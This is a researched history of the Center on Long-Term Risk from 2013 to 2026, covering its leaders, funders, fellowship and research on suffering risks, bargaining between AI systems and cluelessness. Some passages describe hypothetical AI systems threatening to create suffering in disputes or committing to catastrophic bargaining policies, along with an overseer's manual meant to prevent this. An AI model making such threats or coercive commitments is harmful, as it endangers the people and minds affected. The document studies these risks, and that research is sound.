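# Leaders and notable researchers of the Center on Long-Term Risk, from 2013 to 2026

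## Jonas Vollmer and the years from FRI to CLR, 2013–2020

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a small research charity in London. Its staff study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause suffering on an enormous scale, and what might make that less likely. They also make grants and train younger researchers. CLR grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. It began in 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). Jonas Vollmer, one of its founders, helped lead it until June 2020. During his time there, it turned to AI research, moved to London and took its present name.

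A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond what has existed so far. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the idea in a paper in September 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, and Max Daniel of FRI brought it to a wider audience with a talk in Boston in June 2017. Suffering on that scale would mostly occur in artificial minds. FRI's researchers distinguished s-risks caused by malevolence, accident and conflict, and by 2019 they considered conflict among the most important causes. For instance, an AI system in a dispute with someone who cares about suffering could threaten to create a great deal of it.

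Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering. On its *About us* page, the Center on Long-Term Risk states a fairly mild version, that extreme suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness", and says it pursues its aim within a pluralism of values and in cooperation with people who disagree. Stronger versions caused trouble for FRI. Someone who holds one may see little to regret in human extinction, since an empty universe contains no suffering, whereas most effective altruists who work on the long-term future consider extinction one of the worst things that could happen.

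FRI was a research project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a charity active in Switzerland and Germany that also ran several other projects. Two older Swiss groups, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, had run FRI alongside other projects before EAF succeeded them. For most of the period up to 2020, Vollmer was therefore helping to run a foundation with many projects. In March 2020 the staff renamed FRI as CLR and stopped using EAF as a public brand, though the legal entities kept the EAF name. The UK regulator, the Charity Commission, registered a separate charity called CLR on 7 July 2021, according to its *Governing document* entry. Operations moved to the new charity at the end of that year, and EAF ceased operations in 2025, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page.

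### The founders

FRI started in July 2013 with no money at all. Volunteers did the work that year, and expenses in 2014 came to $28,422.

Brian Tomasik supplied much of the early thinking. He had published essays on reducing suffering on his website since 2006, and on 11 July 2013 he opened a Facebook poll to name a new organisation that would study future suffering. That October he left his job as a software engineer at Microsoft to concentrate on research. The EA Forum's *Brian Tomasik* entry describes him as a co-founder of FRI, and he is still one of CLR's advisers. CLR's *Team* page lists Vollmer, who has degrees in medicine and economics, as a co-founder.

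Adriano Mannino and Lukas Gloor are often named alongside these people. Mannino co-founded EAF, and the foundation's board credited him as the main creative mind behind many of its activities but did not describe him as a founder of FRI. Gloor wrote some of FRI's central papers. The Foundational Research Institute's *FRI Financial Statement 2016* lists him as president of the foundation's board in June 2017, with Vollmer as vice-president, but this does not show who was there in 2013.

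Mannino had been president before. In an undated statement, the Effective Altruism Foundation announced that the board had accepted his resignation as both president and member the previous week. The EA Newsletter (2017) reported the news on 5 January, so he resigned at the turn of the year or shortly before. The foundation listed strategic differences between him and the management first, followed by his wish to concentrate on research and writing, and conflicts of interest that might arise from new projects he planned to co-found. The board's wording was warm, and it said that separate projects would better serve their shared goal.

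### From 25 posts to seven

EAF also changed its executive management at the end of 2016. EAF's *Annual Review 2017* doesn't name anyone involved, so it is unclear whether Mannino's exit was that change or only coincided with it. The new management concluded that EAF had doubled in 2016, from about 12.5 to 25 full-time posts, without adequate long-term planning in some areas. A year later it had 18.5. About half of the reduction came from spinning off Sentience Politics, a project for animal-welfare ballot initiatives in Switzerland, which became independent in 2017. The project's research arm became the Sentience Institute, with a $60,000 seed grant from EAF. Vollmer stayed on the board of Sentience Politics, according to EAF's *Update on the future of Sentience Politics*.

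Even after this, research on s-risks was a minority of the Effective Altruism Foundation's work. Its plans for 2018 allocated FRI 33% of a provisional budget of about 954,000 Swiss francs. Community building in the German-speaking countries got 28%, fundraising 24%, and a project on wild animal suffering the rest. The community staff supported 32 local groups and had just run a conference in Berlin for 350 people. The fundraisers worked mainly through Raising for Effective Giving, which asked professional poker players for donations and had collected about €3 million since 2014.

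Stefan Torges became Co-Executive Director alongside Vollmer in 2018, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF) plans for 2019. This is the earliest firm date for the shared title. In the same plans, EAF announced that it would pass most of its community building to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), to a network for local groups called LEAN, and to the groups themselves, so that its staff could concentrate on their core priorities. EAF later gave 2018 as the year of the handover, but the work evidently continued into 2019. That August, the staff realised that they had not done enough to keep national coordination in Germany going, and they put in extra time to repair it. The wild-animal project left EAF in January 2019, when it merged with another group to form the Wild Animal Initiative.

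EAF estimated that its fundraising led poker players to give $5.16 million in 2018 that they would not otherwise have donated, more than five times EAF's annual budget. But growth in poker had stalled, attempts to copy the model in other industries had failed, and only about a third of the 2018 money went to charities concerned with the long-term future. EAF's leaders had also come to think that the best opportunities were with individual scholars and little-known research groups, which their style of fundraising did not suit. They kept the poker project but stopped trying to expand it, and they listed changing course too slowly among their mistakes of 2018.

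So the case for the turn rested on the judgement that s-risks from AI matter more than the other causes, and a donor who disagreed had reason to regret the turn. EAF's staff acknowledged this when they listed the beliefs a donor should hold before supporting them. One was that there is at least a 5–10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

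### The guidelines and the grant

FRI's relations with the rest of the field were poor until about 2018. Researchers working on extinction risks and those working on s-risks collaborated little, though they had similar interests, especially AI. In its review of 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation described a long effort to change this. Its staff had asked others in the movement for feedback and, in response, had shifted away from publicly advocating their moral views and towards research.

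In 2019 EAF worked with Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, on two sets of guidelines for writing about astronomical stakes. In his, Beckstead recommended that writers in the wider community include concerns that matter to people worried about s-risks, such as the possibility that humanity survives into a badly flawed future. In its own, EAF asked suffering-focused writers to discuss pessimistic views of the future with more nuance, consider stressing cooperation and moral uncertainty, keep to practical questions where possible, and anticipate misreadings. EAF's staff also wanted anyone persuaded by their writings to share their commitment against violence.

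Open Philanthropy recommended granting EAF $1 million over two years, with Beckstead as one of the two investigators. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, dates the award to July 2019. Open Philanthropy had felt "ambivalent about EAF's work to date" and thought that speculative work centred on suffering could backfire if people communicated it carelessly. It said a major purpose of the grant was to encourage more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share. EAF expected the guidelines to increase interest from major funders and cited this grant.

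A commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, objected that the exchange was lopsided. The commenter argued that classical utilitarians could easily mention astronomical suffering because they already regarded it as terrible, while authors who favoured suffering-focused ethics had to "include some of the best arguments against" their own positions. The commenter suggested that two organisations might be better, one for s-risk research and one to argue openly for suffering-focused ethics. Vollmer answered that both documents expected writers to do much the same thing, which was to state their own views honestly and include the arguments that matter to others. He thought balanced writing would also persuade more effective altruists. He added that most of the feedback had been positive and that EAF could drop the guidelines if they worked badly. The commenter partly agreed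 but still saw a difference in what each side had to do.

The objection seems right about the texts. One document called for discussing a practical concern, while the other called for presenting the case against one's own ethics. Whether that was a bad bargain depends on what one wanted from EAF. The bargain brought money and attention to research on s-risks, and 21 researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere came to a workshop near San Francisco in May 2019. But the bargain was probably a loss for the spread of suffering-focused ethics as such. EAF conceded that it had not gathered feedback on the guidelines systematically enough and had published them too late. It planned to evaluate their effects at the end of 2020, then postponed this by a few months.

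### London, and what EAF thought had gone wrong

Late in 2019 EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to Primrose Hill in London, with a team of six. It wanted to recruit and keep staff, and to be closer to other researchers in London and Oxford. The move was expensive. The planned cost per full-time post rose from about $77,000 in 2019 ($925,000 for 12 posts) to about $134,000 in 2020 ($994,000 for 7.4 posts). Berlin had offered free office space and cheaper living. Some supporters disliked the move and thought EAF hadn't considered it properly, an impression EAF attributed to its own careless communication.

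The move also reversed an earlier plan to act as the hub of a global network. EAF's leaders had set out that plan at the end of 2018, writing that they could not offer researchers the kind of environment that universities and AI companies could. In 2019 they published a study of research groups that had changed their fields, and concluded that they had to deal seriously with their own lack of research leadership and that their researchers should work closer together.

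By the end of 2019, research had become EAF's main work, but the foundation had no lead researcher with academic experience and management skills. It hoped that Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics whom it had hired part-time, would take the role in mid-2020. The team was satisfied with its internal drafts and circulated nine articles and working papers among workshop participants, but it fell short of its goals for work that it could publish or at least share with peers. A year earlier, EAF had criticized itself for neglecting to consolidate its research and publish an agenda. It now had an agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, with Clifton as the main author.

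Other entries on the list of mistakes concern management. Two job offers for support posts led to no lasting hire, which partly explains why $600,000 in EAF's grant fund remained unspent. The organisation had no reliable routine for annual planning, and its leaders did not foresee how much the shift to s-risk research would change everyone's daily work. This is a self-assessment written partly for donors, but it is specific enough to be useful and is consistent with the fall in staff numbers.

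The new name followed on 6 March 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that "Foundational Research Institute" sounded grandiose for such a small group, that UK law protects the word "institute", and that the name suggested mainly academic publishing, although the staff also made grants and ran workshops. "Effective Altruism Foundation" no longer described the work, and people confused it with CEA. The staff started with more than 600 ideas. They deliberately left "suffering" out of the name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism, and put it in the tagline and mission statement instead. This choice fits the previous year's guidelines.

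### After June 2020

Vollmer left three months later, in June 2020. In its review of that year, the Center on Long-Term Risk noted his departure without giving a reason and said that a new director was in a trial period.

Almost immediately afterwards, in July 2020, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) hired him to lead EA Funds, a platform through which donors give to four funds and let specialist managers choose the grants. In December he passed probation and began reporting directly to CEA's board, which made EA Funds independent of CEA's management. Donations to the four funds rose by 45% that year to $6.5 million, though CEA attributed part of the growth to other causes. Vollmer writes on his EA Forum profile that he later helped set up the Atlas Fellowship, a talent search and student scholarship programme.

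He then co-founded and co-led Macroscopic Ventures, a non-profit that makes grants and investments. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry, the organization gave about $30 million in grants in 2025 for work on conflict involving AI, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems. The first two are close to CLR's subjects. Its past grantees include CLR, which Vollmer also helped to found.

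He also returned to CLR for a time. A version of its *Transparency* page headed December 2021 lists him as one of five trustees of the newly independent charity. He has since left the board, and CLR now lists him as an adviser.

He also works with the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. He runs the group's appeal and answers its donors on his page on Manifund, a site where projects raise donations. In September 2025 he reported there, writing as "we", a $1.44 million grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another $3.05 million from private donors. He gives no job title on the page, and fundraising is the only part of his role shown there.

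## Stefan Torges, Jesse Clifton and their successors, 2020–2026

In the five years after Vollmer left, CLR tried out a new director, then was led by a group of researchers, a single executive director, two directors, and finally one again. Stefan Torges ran its operations for the first part of this period. Jesse Clifton, the statistician who wrote its research agenda, was its most important researcher and later its head, until he concluded that he could not tell whether its work did more good than harm.

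### Who was in charge

In its review of 2020, CLR did not name the director it was trying out. Two members of the operations staff, chief operating officer Alfredo Parra and a part-time analyst, had left, and Torges took over their work with Amrit Sidhu-Brar, a new part-time colleague.

Torges had previously worked on EAF's other projects. According to The Org's *Stefan Torges* profile, he spent a year at Sentience Politics, where he organised a conference and a political campaign, and then led the poker fundraising project from December 2016 to December 2018. He had been Co-Executive Director of EAF with Vollmer, but at CLR his title was Director of Operations.

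By the end of 2021, CLR was moving to a structure with no overall director. Its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* describes "wide-ranging authority and responsibility" for three lead researchers, who set their own and their teams' priorities. Clifton led a group on the causes of conflict. Emery Cooper worked alone, mainly on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that one has reason to cooperate with similar agents elsewhere in the universe because one's own choice is evidence of theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had one research assistant, divided his time between ECL and forecasting AI. A board of five trustees decided on CLR's leadership and structure. Staff generally thought the board was effective, though they disagreed about how well it had resolved one incident.

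This arrangement lasted less than two years. Kokotajlo left for OpenAI in 2022, and by the end of that year six researchers worked in Clifton's group and two, Cooper and Tristan Cook, worked outside it. In 2023 CLR moved to a single Executive Director, Clifton. Torges left the same year, and Sidhu-Brar succeeded him. Clifton reported both changes without giving reasons, but he already led most of the researchers, so the new title partly recognised his existing role.

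Clifton was a lead researcher before he served as Executive Director from 2023 to January 2025. People sometimes mistakenly date the start of his directorship to 2020, an easy error because his successors thanked him for five years of leadership.

According to his profile on The Org, Torges was also Managing Director and Co-Executive Director of Polaris Ventures, CLR's most important funder, from May 2021 to June 2023. If those dates are right, he was helping to run CLR and its main funder at the same time. According to Forethought's *Stefan Torges* page, he was managing director of the funder, listed under its later name, Macroscopic Ventures, and oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants. He has also led the fellowship at Non-Trivial and is now Head of Strategic Initiatives at Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI.

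### What Clifton's agenda asked

Clifton's 2019 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, considers a world in which several powerful AI systems act for different people, companies or states. It examines why such systems might end up in destructive conflict when all of them would prefer a deal, and what their developers could do about it beforehand. For example, one side may be unable to make its promises believable, or may misjudge the other's strength or determination, which are both problems familiar from the study of war.

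Other reasons come from how people build the systems. Suppose two systems have to divide 100 units of a resource. The first has learned that equal shares are fair and demands 50. The second has learned that shares should follow contributions, and it demands 70 because its owner contributed 70% of the work, which brings the total to 120. The two may still fight, even though neither is malicious or stupid and each would honour a deal it considered fair. Game theorists call this an equilibrium selection problem, because several stable agreements are possible and the parties have to agree on the same one. Prior beliefs can cause a similar problem, since a system that starts out too confident that others are bluffing will ignore a real threat.

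In 2020 Clifton and his colleagues came to think that AI developers might reduce these risks by coordinating on certain features of their systems. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted their 2021 paper on disagreements about fairness. Later work dealt more closely with existing AI. With outside collaborators, CLR's researchers adapted the board game Diplomacy into a test of how well language models cooperate. They also planned an "overseer's manual" to advise the people in charge of advanced systems on how to keep those systems from committing to catastrophic bargaining policies.

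Outsiders saw little of this. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), Clifton's group had not shared a significant majority of that year's research with its intended readers, partly because drawing attention to s-risks could itself do harm. The group's main public series of posts that year got little engagement. In a testimonial for the same appeal, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety group, credited CLR with "small amounts of legible-to-me progress" and complained of dead ends, but was glad somebody was doing the job. At the end of 2023, Clifton wrote of a large "research debt" and made writing things up the priority for the next six months.

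### One large funder and a shortfall

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) budgeted $1.83 million for 2021, with 13.7 full-time posts, nearly double the previous year's money and staff. It could afford this largely because of support from the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a Swiss non-profit. In its review of 2021, CLR acknowledged that it might have serious difficulty keeping up its operations without CERR's continued support.

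CERR was renamed Polaris Ventures and later Macroscopic Ventures. It was founded in 2019 and first changed its name in July 2022, when it had about $200 million, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry. The EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry calls CERR "now Macroscopic Ventures", and the foundation itself, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, credits Macroscopic with the $15 million that CERR committed to set it up. The second change probably came early in 2025, because Clifton was still writing "Polaris" that January and an EA Forum entry had the newest name by March.

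CERR supported CLR financially, and CLR's staff advised CERR on its grants. Based partly on their recommendations, CERR invested in the AI company Anthropic, endowed the Cooperative AI Foundation, and gave $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a laboratory on the foundations of cooperative AI. The advisers were satisfied with the size and rigour of their recommendations but admitted that they had mostly looked at opportunities they heard of through people they knew.

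CLR ran short of money in late 2022. It cut its original 2023 budget by 30%, and some staff took voluntary pay cuts. Together, these measures stretched its reserves to six months of spending. CLR attributed the shortfall only to "recent events". Its appeal, *Center on Long-Term Risk 2023 Fundraiser*, had a minimum goal of $750,000, enough for nine months, and a main goal of $2.17 million, enough for twelve. When asked in the comments what would happen if donors gave less than the minimum, CLR's representative replied that the charity might have to shrink but was very unlikely to become insolvent in the short term.

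The official accounts look healthier than the appeal, at least at first. The Charity Commission's *CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* page has these totals:

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million |
| 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million |

Despite the crisis, the charity's income in 2022 was nearly twice its spending, probably because much of that income was reserves taken over from EAF. The surplus of about £1.66 million almost equalled the charity's net assets at the end of the year, so it must have started 2022 with almost none. The 2023 figures are better evidence of a recovery. Income exceeded spending by about £1 million, and spending rose despite the planned cuts. However, uncertainty about funding had delayed the replacement of community-building staff who left.

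### Why Clifton resigned

Clifton announced in January 2025 that he was stepping down. Over the previous year or so, he had become convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce s-risks, meaning that he could not say whether such efforts reduce or increase total suffering in expectation. He thought the same might be true of efforts to improve total welfare in general.

The argument begins with the fact that most of an action's consequences lie far in the future, where nobody can trace them. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, explains why we can't count on these unknown effects to cancel out so that only the foreseeable ones matter: they are unlikely to balance exactly, and they are probably larger than the ones we can assess. Even if we were confident that a malaria charity does more good in the short run than one that grants children's wishes,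 we still wouldn't know which does more good in the end.

An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to cluelessness. Suppose a proposal for making AI systems bargain more peacefully prevents 100 units of suffering if it works, but adds 150 units if it backfires, perhaps by alerting someone to the power of threats. If p is the probability that it works, the expected reduction in suffering is 100p − 150(1 − p), or 250p − 150, which is positive only if p is above 0.6.

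| Probability that it works | Expected reduction in suffering |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −25 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +25 |
| 0.8 | +50 |

Suppose the evidence is so thin that any value of p between 0.5 and 0.8 is equally defensible. A conventional Bayesian, who insists on a single probability, might choose the midpoint of 0.65, get an expected benefit of 12.5 units and go ahead. Someone who accepts imprecise probabilities keeps the whole range, because nothing in the evidence favours the midpoint over its neighbours. Under a common rule called maximality, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the range. The proposal is better than doing nothing under some of these probabilities and worse under others, so neither option counts as better.

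This is different from a tie, which any small bonus would break. If the proposal also brought a guaranteed benefit of 5 units, the range would only move to between −20 and +55, and the verdict would stay the same. The rule permits both options but leaves no reason to prefer s-risk work to something else, which is a serious matter for the person who has to lead that work.

Much depends on whether a rational person may refuse to assign a single probability to a claim. In *Winning isn't enough*, published two months before the resignation, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argued against settling this by asking which way of reasoning performs best. They held that "good performance" offers very little guidance without further principles about what to believe, and that those principles leave room for imprecise probabilities.

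CLR's staff already had this worry in 2021, when they described their best candidate interventions as either indirect or "non-robust". After long discussions of how attempts to shape the future could go wrong, some had begun to read about decisions under deep uncertainty. Clifton's fellow researchers on the conceptual team, Anthony DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, came to a view similar to his. The other staff and the board did not, and still favoured the existing priorities.

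Clifton went part-time at CLR, mostly to help with the handover, and joined Polaris part-time to lead its grantmaking on animal welfare and help with grants related to AI. He thought his overall moral views were more likely to support work on animal welfare, but he was not confident that it escaped the same argument. That caution seems right, because better conditions for hens, though easier to verify than a safer bargaining policy, also have effects over centuries that nobody can trace. He wrote of "no small sense of loss" after six years of considering s-risks the most important thing to work on.

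Commenters have suggested ways to resist the conclusion. One, responding to the announcement, argued that an action's effects over its first hundred years or so are a good approximation of its total effects. That would preserve the case for ordinary charity but do little for CLR's, which rests entirely on the far future. A commenter on *Winning isn't enough* suggested that even for someone who is clueless now, planning to learn more and act once the evidence favors one option might be better than doing nothing. The commenter conceded that this fails if one cannot tell whether any given consideration counts for or against an action.

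A later essay, *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, argues that maximality is not the only test of whether one choice is better justified than another, and points out that the range of plausible probabilities has no sharp edge. In the example above, the case against the proposal depends on values of p below 0.6. If those values are much less plausible than the rest, it seems odd to let them block the proposal. But this helps only people who can judge those values less plausible, which someone thoroughly clueless about backfire cannot do. The disagreement is therefore over how much anyone can learn about the ways s-risk work goes wrong.

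### Cook and Taylor

Tristan Cook became Managing Director and Mia Taylor Interim Research Director. Cook, a mathematician, had modelled when to spend money on AI safety and how likely our civilisation is to meet aliens, and had recently led the community team. Taylor led the empirical researchers. When she took the post, she gave herself four months to explore other options.

In their reply to Clifton, they agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that people are probably unaware of many important considerations. They added that robustness is a particular problem for s-risk work because the outcomes it aims to prevent are unlikely. They remained convinced that CLR's mission should continue, but did not say which step of Clifton's argument fails.

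The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* answered it better. Most research would go into a subject that outsiders could follow and that would build ties with AI companies and other safety researchers. The staff considered the characters that language models develop, long interactions between several models, and AI assistants for research on strategy, and chose the first. They would also study "strategic readiness", meaning when and how an intervention reliably reduces s-risks. Building skills now and waiting for better evidence before intervening is close to what the commenter had proposed, and it makes sense if research can reduce the uncertainty.

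Taylor left at the end of August 2025 to become a researcher at Forethought. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) explained that she expected to do more good by working on other priorities within longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. According to a footnote, this was largely because she does not hold suffering-focused ethics. CLR had lost two research leaders in eight months, for unrelated reasons. Clifton had left because he doubted that anyone could know whether the work helped.

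Cook has led CLR alone since then, with two people leading research under him. Niels Warncke took over the empirical work on models' characters, and DiGiovanni leads the work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off. DiGiovanni had shared Clifton's doubts in January 2025 but stayed. Leskelä and Macé are no longer on the staff.

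### The fellowship and the board

All three of these leaders first came to CLR as summer research fellows. Torges launched the programme in 2020, when CLR received 67 applications and made 11 offers. All 11 people accepted, though two postponed until 2021. The first round led directly to at least four hires and two grants, and a year later three of the 2021 fellows took permanent posts. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists the fellows of every year, and five of them went on to lead CLR or part of its research:

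| Person | Year of fellowship | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 2020 | Lead researcher |
| Anthony DiGiovanni | 2020 | Research lead, safe Pareto improvements |
| Tristan Cook | 2021 | Managing Director |
| Mia Taylor | 2022 | Interim Research Director |
| Niels Warncke | 2024 | Leader of the empirical research |

This was a cheap and effective solution for a charity that had struggled in 2019 to find research leadership. It also meant that people rose quickly. Cook went from fellow to sole head in four years. Other fellows moved on to groups such as Redwood Research and Rethink Priorities, but CLR has not systematically assessed how much it changed their careers.

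CLR cut its fellowship to four places in 2025, despite record applications, because the staff wanted to mentor each fellow closely. It offered eight in 2026. That June it also began to take on research affiliates, who work independently on subjects outside its main agendas (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Summer Update 2026*, 2026).

In late 2026 CLR has nine staff, including Cook, and four affiliates. It had 17 employees in 2024, according to the Charity Commission. Its money now comes from individual donors and several institutions. These institutions still include Macroscopic, along with Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

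The board has six trustees: Clifton, Taylor, Torges, Max Daniel, Tobias Baumann and Linh Chi Nguyen. Torges joined it on 3 July 2023, just after he stopped running operations. Clifton and Taylor now help oversee CLR's mission, although one of them doubted that anyone could knowingly advance it and the other ranked different priorities above it. All six have worked for CLR or its predecessor or helped manage its grant fund, so they know the organisation well, but none is a real outsider.

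## Max Daniel, Kaj Sotala and David Althaus: what could cause extreme suffering

Max Daniel, whose 2017 talk brought s-risks to a wider audience, thought that deliberate cruelty was only a small part of the danger. CLR's researchers have since come to a very different view. David Althaus argued in 2020 that sadistic and ruthless people could do lasting damage if they came to power, and CLR now studies how similar traits might appear in AI systems. Kaj Sotala, who was at FRI in 2015, worked on how superintelligent AI could cause or prevent suffering on a vast scale.

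### Daniel's talk in Boston

In *S-risks*, Daniel (2017) ranked risks by their scope (how many individuals they affect) and their severity (how bad the outcome is for each one). A fatal car crash is severe but affects few people. Daniel considered life in a battery cage so bad that it is better for a chicken never to exist. He put s-risks at roughly that severity, with a scope that could include all sentient life in the universe. Extinction would remove everything valuable, but an s-risk would also add a great deal that is bad in itself, so he called s-risks the worst existential risks.

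Daniel argued that the severity of s-risks does not by itself make preventing them the best thing anyone can do. They are the worst risks by his definition, but a terrible outcome may be impossible or beyond anyone's power to prevent. The case for working on s-risks therefore also depends on how likely they are, whether anything can reduce them, and how many people are already trying.

Daniel argued that s-risks require only artificial minds that can suffer and superintelligent AI, both of which people already had other reasons to expect. He concluded that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. This is the weakest part of the talk, because the two developments show only that s-risks are possible. Extinction needs only a powerful system with the wrong goals, while an s-risk also needs enormous numbers of minds and some reason for them to suffer. But an s-risk could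 arise even under an AI that obeys its owners, so it is hard to say which is likelier. Daniel placed the burden of proof on anyone who worries about AI-related extinction but not about s-risks, which seems too convenient.

Daniel discussed the main objection, that a universe full of suffering is so specific an outcome that somebody would have to aim for it, and hardly anybody would. He agreed that people were very unlikely to build an AI whose ultimate goal was to create suffering, but he thought suffering could arise in other ways. The first artificial minds might be unable to communicate, so their makers could hurt them without noticing. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might run simulations containing sentient beings, or create worker programs that learn through something like pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate.

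Daniel illustrated another route, conflict, with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a technician wants a digital copy of a woman to run her owner's home. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He makes her suffer only to get her to obey. Daniel also pointed to wars and factory farming as real cases of mass suffering that mostly do not come from malice. This is a good answer to the objection, but it shows only that malice isn't necessary, not that it is a small part of the risk.

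He also denied that the argument was a version of Pascal's wager, in which the horror of hell outweighs any doubt about whether hell exists. He said the worry rests on scientific theories and evidence about the world, and that the probability of s-risks is not negligible.

Daniel said that some existing work on AI safety already helped reduce s-risks, but not all work against extinction did. Disaster shelters might save humanity without improving its future. Conversely, a guarantee that any superintelligent AI would shut down after 1,000 years would do little against extinction but would prevent long-lasting s-risks. He knew of no organisation in effective altruism other than FRI that explicitly focused on s-risks, and he suggested that easy gains might remain because nobody had looked for them.

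How much suffering matters compared with happiness is a separate question. Daniel asked his audience to imagine a future in which a quarter of the universe is full of suffering and the rest full of happiness. In the published text, which FRI revised on this point in June 2019, he accepts that many people find it plausible that securing a flourishing future matters more than preventing the suffering in it. FRI itself was committed to suffering-focused ethics.

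Daniel introduced himself in Boston as a representative of FRI, not as its director. He later gave extensive feedback on CLR's review of 2020 and is still on CLR's board.

### Sotala on superintelligence and the mind

Kaj Sotala was at FRI by July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, announced its first AI safety grants. He was one of the recipients, according to Timelines.

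In 2017 he and Lukas Gloor published a paper on superintelligence and s-risks. According to the summary in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, they argued that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability, and that superintelligent AI could reduce them as well as cause them. If they are right, people who care mainly about suffering have a reason to influence how such AI develops rather than simply oppose it.

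Sotala also wrote about the separate routes by which AI could lead to catastrophe. The number of routes matters because blocking one leaves the others open. If there were five independent routes, each with a 4% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one did would be about 18%. Showing that one route was far-fetched would lower the total only slightly.

Sotala then turned to psychology, writing a series of posts that treat the mind as many interacting agents. CLR's grant fund supported him, and he expanded the series in 2020. By then CLR listed him as a grantee rather than as staff.

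### Althaus and malevolent people in power

David Althaus and Gloor wrote the 2016 article *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, to which Daniel referred his listeners for a fuller treatment of the subject. They objected to the habit of discussing the future as a choice between extinction and utopia. They argued that humanity could survive into a terrible future, and that even futures without humans could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain.

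Four years later, with funding from CLR, Althaus wrote *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) with Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering. The paper begins with four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). People who score high on one tend to score high on the others. The traits are fairly stable over a lifetime and partly heritable. Most people have a little of them, so Althaus and Baumann used the word "malevolent" only for people with highly elevated levels of at least some of them.

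They then argued that such people often rise to power. Narcissists and Machiavellians tend to crave it, and anyone reluctant to betray or murder rivals is at a disadvantage in an unstable country without the rule of law. Their main examples were Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who were directly involved in several of the greatest atrocities in history. Althaus and Baumann acknowledged that this is a correlation, and that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm. They replied that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but caused much less harm, so personality probably made some difference.

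The last step, from terrible rulers to a terrible long-term future, is the most speculative. Malevolent leaders might make wars, arms races and permanent totalitarian rule more likely, but Althaus and Baumann called the evidence for such links "fairly weak". They gave more specific scenarios involving advanced AI, in which a reckless head of an AI project might ignore warning signs, or a leader who readily makes threats could turn a dispute into a catastrophe. A sadistic dictator could rule forever if obedient AI left nobody able to restrain him and a copy of his mind ran on a computer, so that he never died.

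Althaus and Baumann's favoured remedy was a test for malevolence that people cannot cheat. Clever people can lie in interviews and questionnaires, so they considered using reports from former colleagues, and perhaps brain scans. But researchers would have to calibrate the scans on diagnosed psychopaths, who are often the impulsive ones who got caught. The scans might therefore miss the most dangerous people, who plan ahead and avoid diagnosis. Althaus and Baumann thought the tests might work like security clearances, for a few very powerful posts.

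They admitted that such tests would make mistakes. *What is malevolence*, a longer essay on the same subject, puts the prevalence of psychopathy at at least about 2%. If 20 of 1,000 candidates for high office were malevolent, a test that caught 90% of them but also flagged 5% of everyone else would flag 18 malevolent candidates and 49 harmless ones. Almost three in four of the people flagged would be harmless, and two malevolent candidates would pass. Being flagged could therefore justify a closer look at a candidate, but not a ban. Governments could also abuse the tests by branding their opponents psychopaths.

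Single survey questions are an even worse guide, because screening people with one could exclude too much of the population to be useful. The same essay mentions a study of more than 37,000 people in which over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too.

Althaus and Baumann's most controversial proposal was that if parents ever use genetic enhancement to have unusually intelligent children, they should also avoid embryos with the highest predicted levels of dark traits, for example those above the 99th percentile. They did not advocate genetic enhancement itself. They worried that a regime could use the same methods to breed out rebelliousness, and considered public advocacy premature. They also supported more conventional measures, such as strengthening democracy and screening the people whose feedback trains powerful AI systems.

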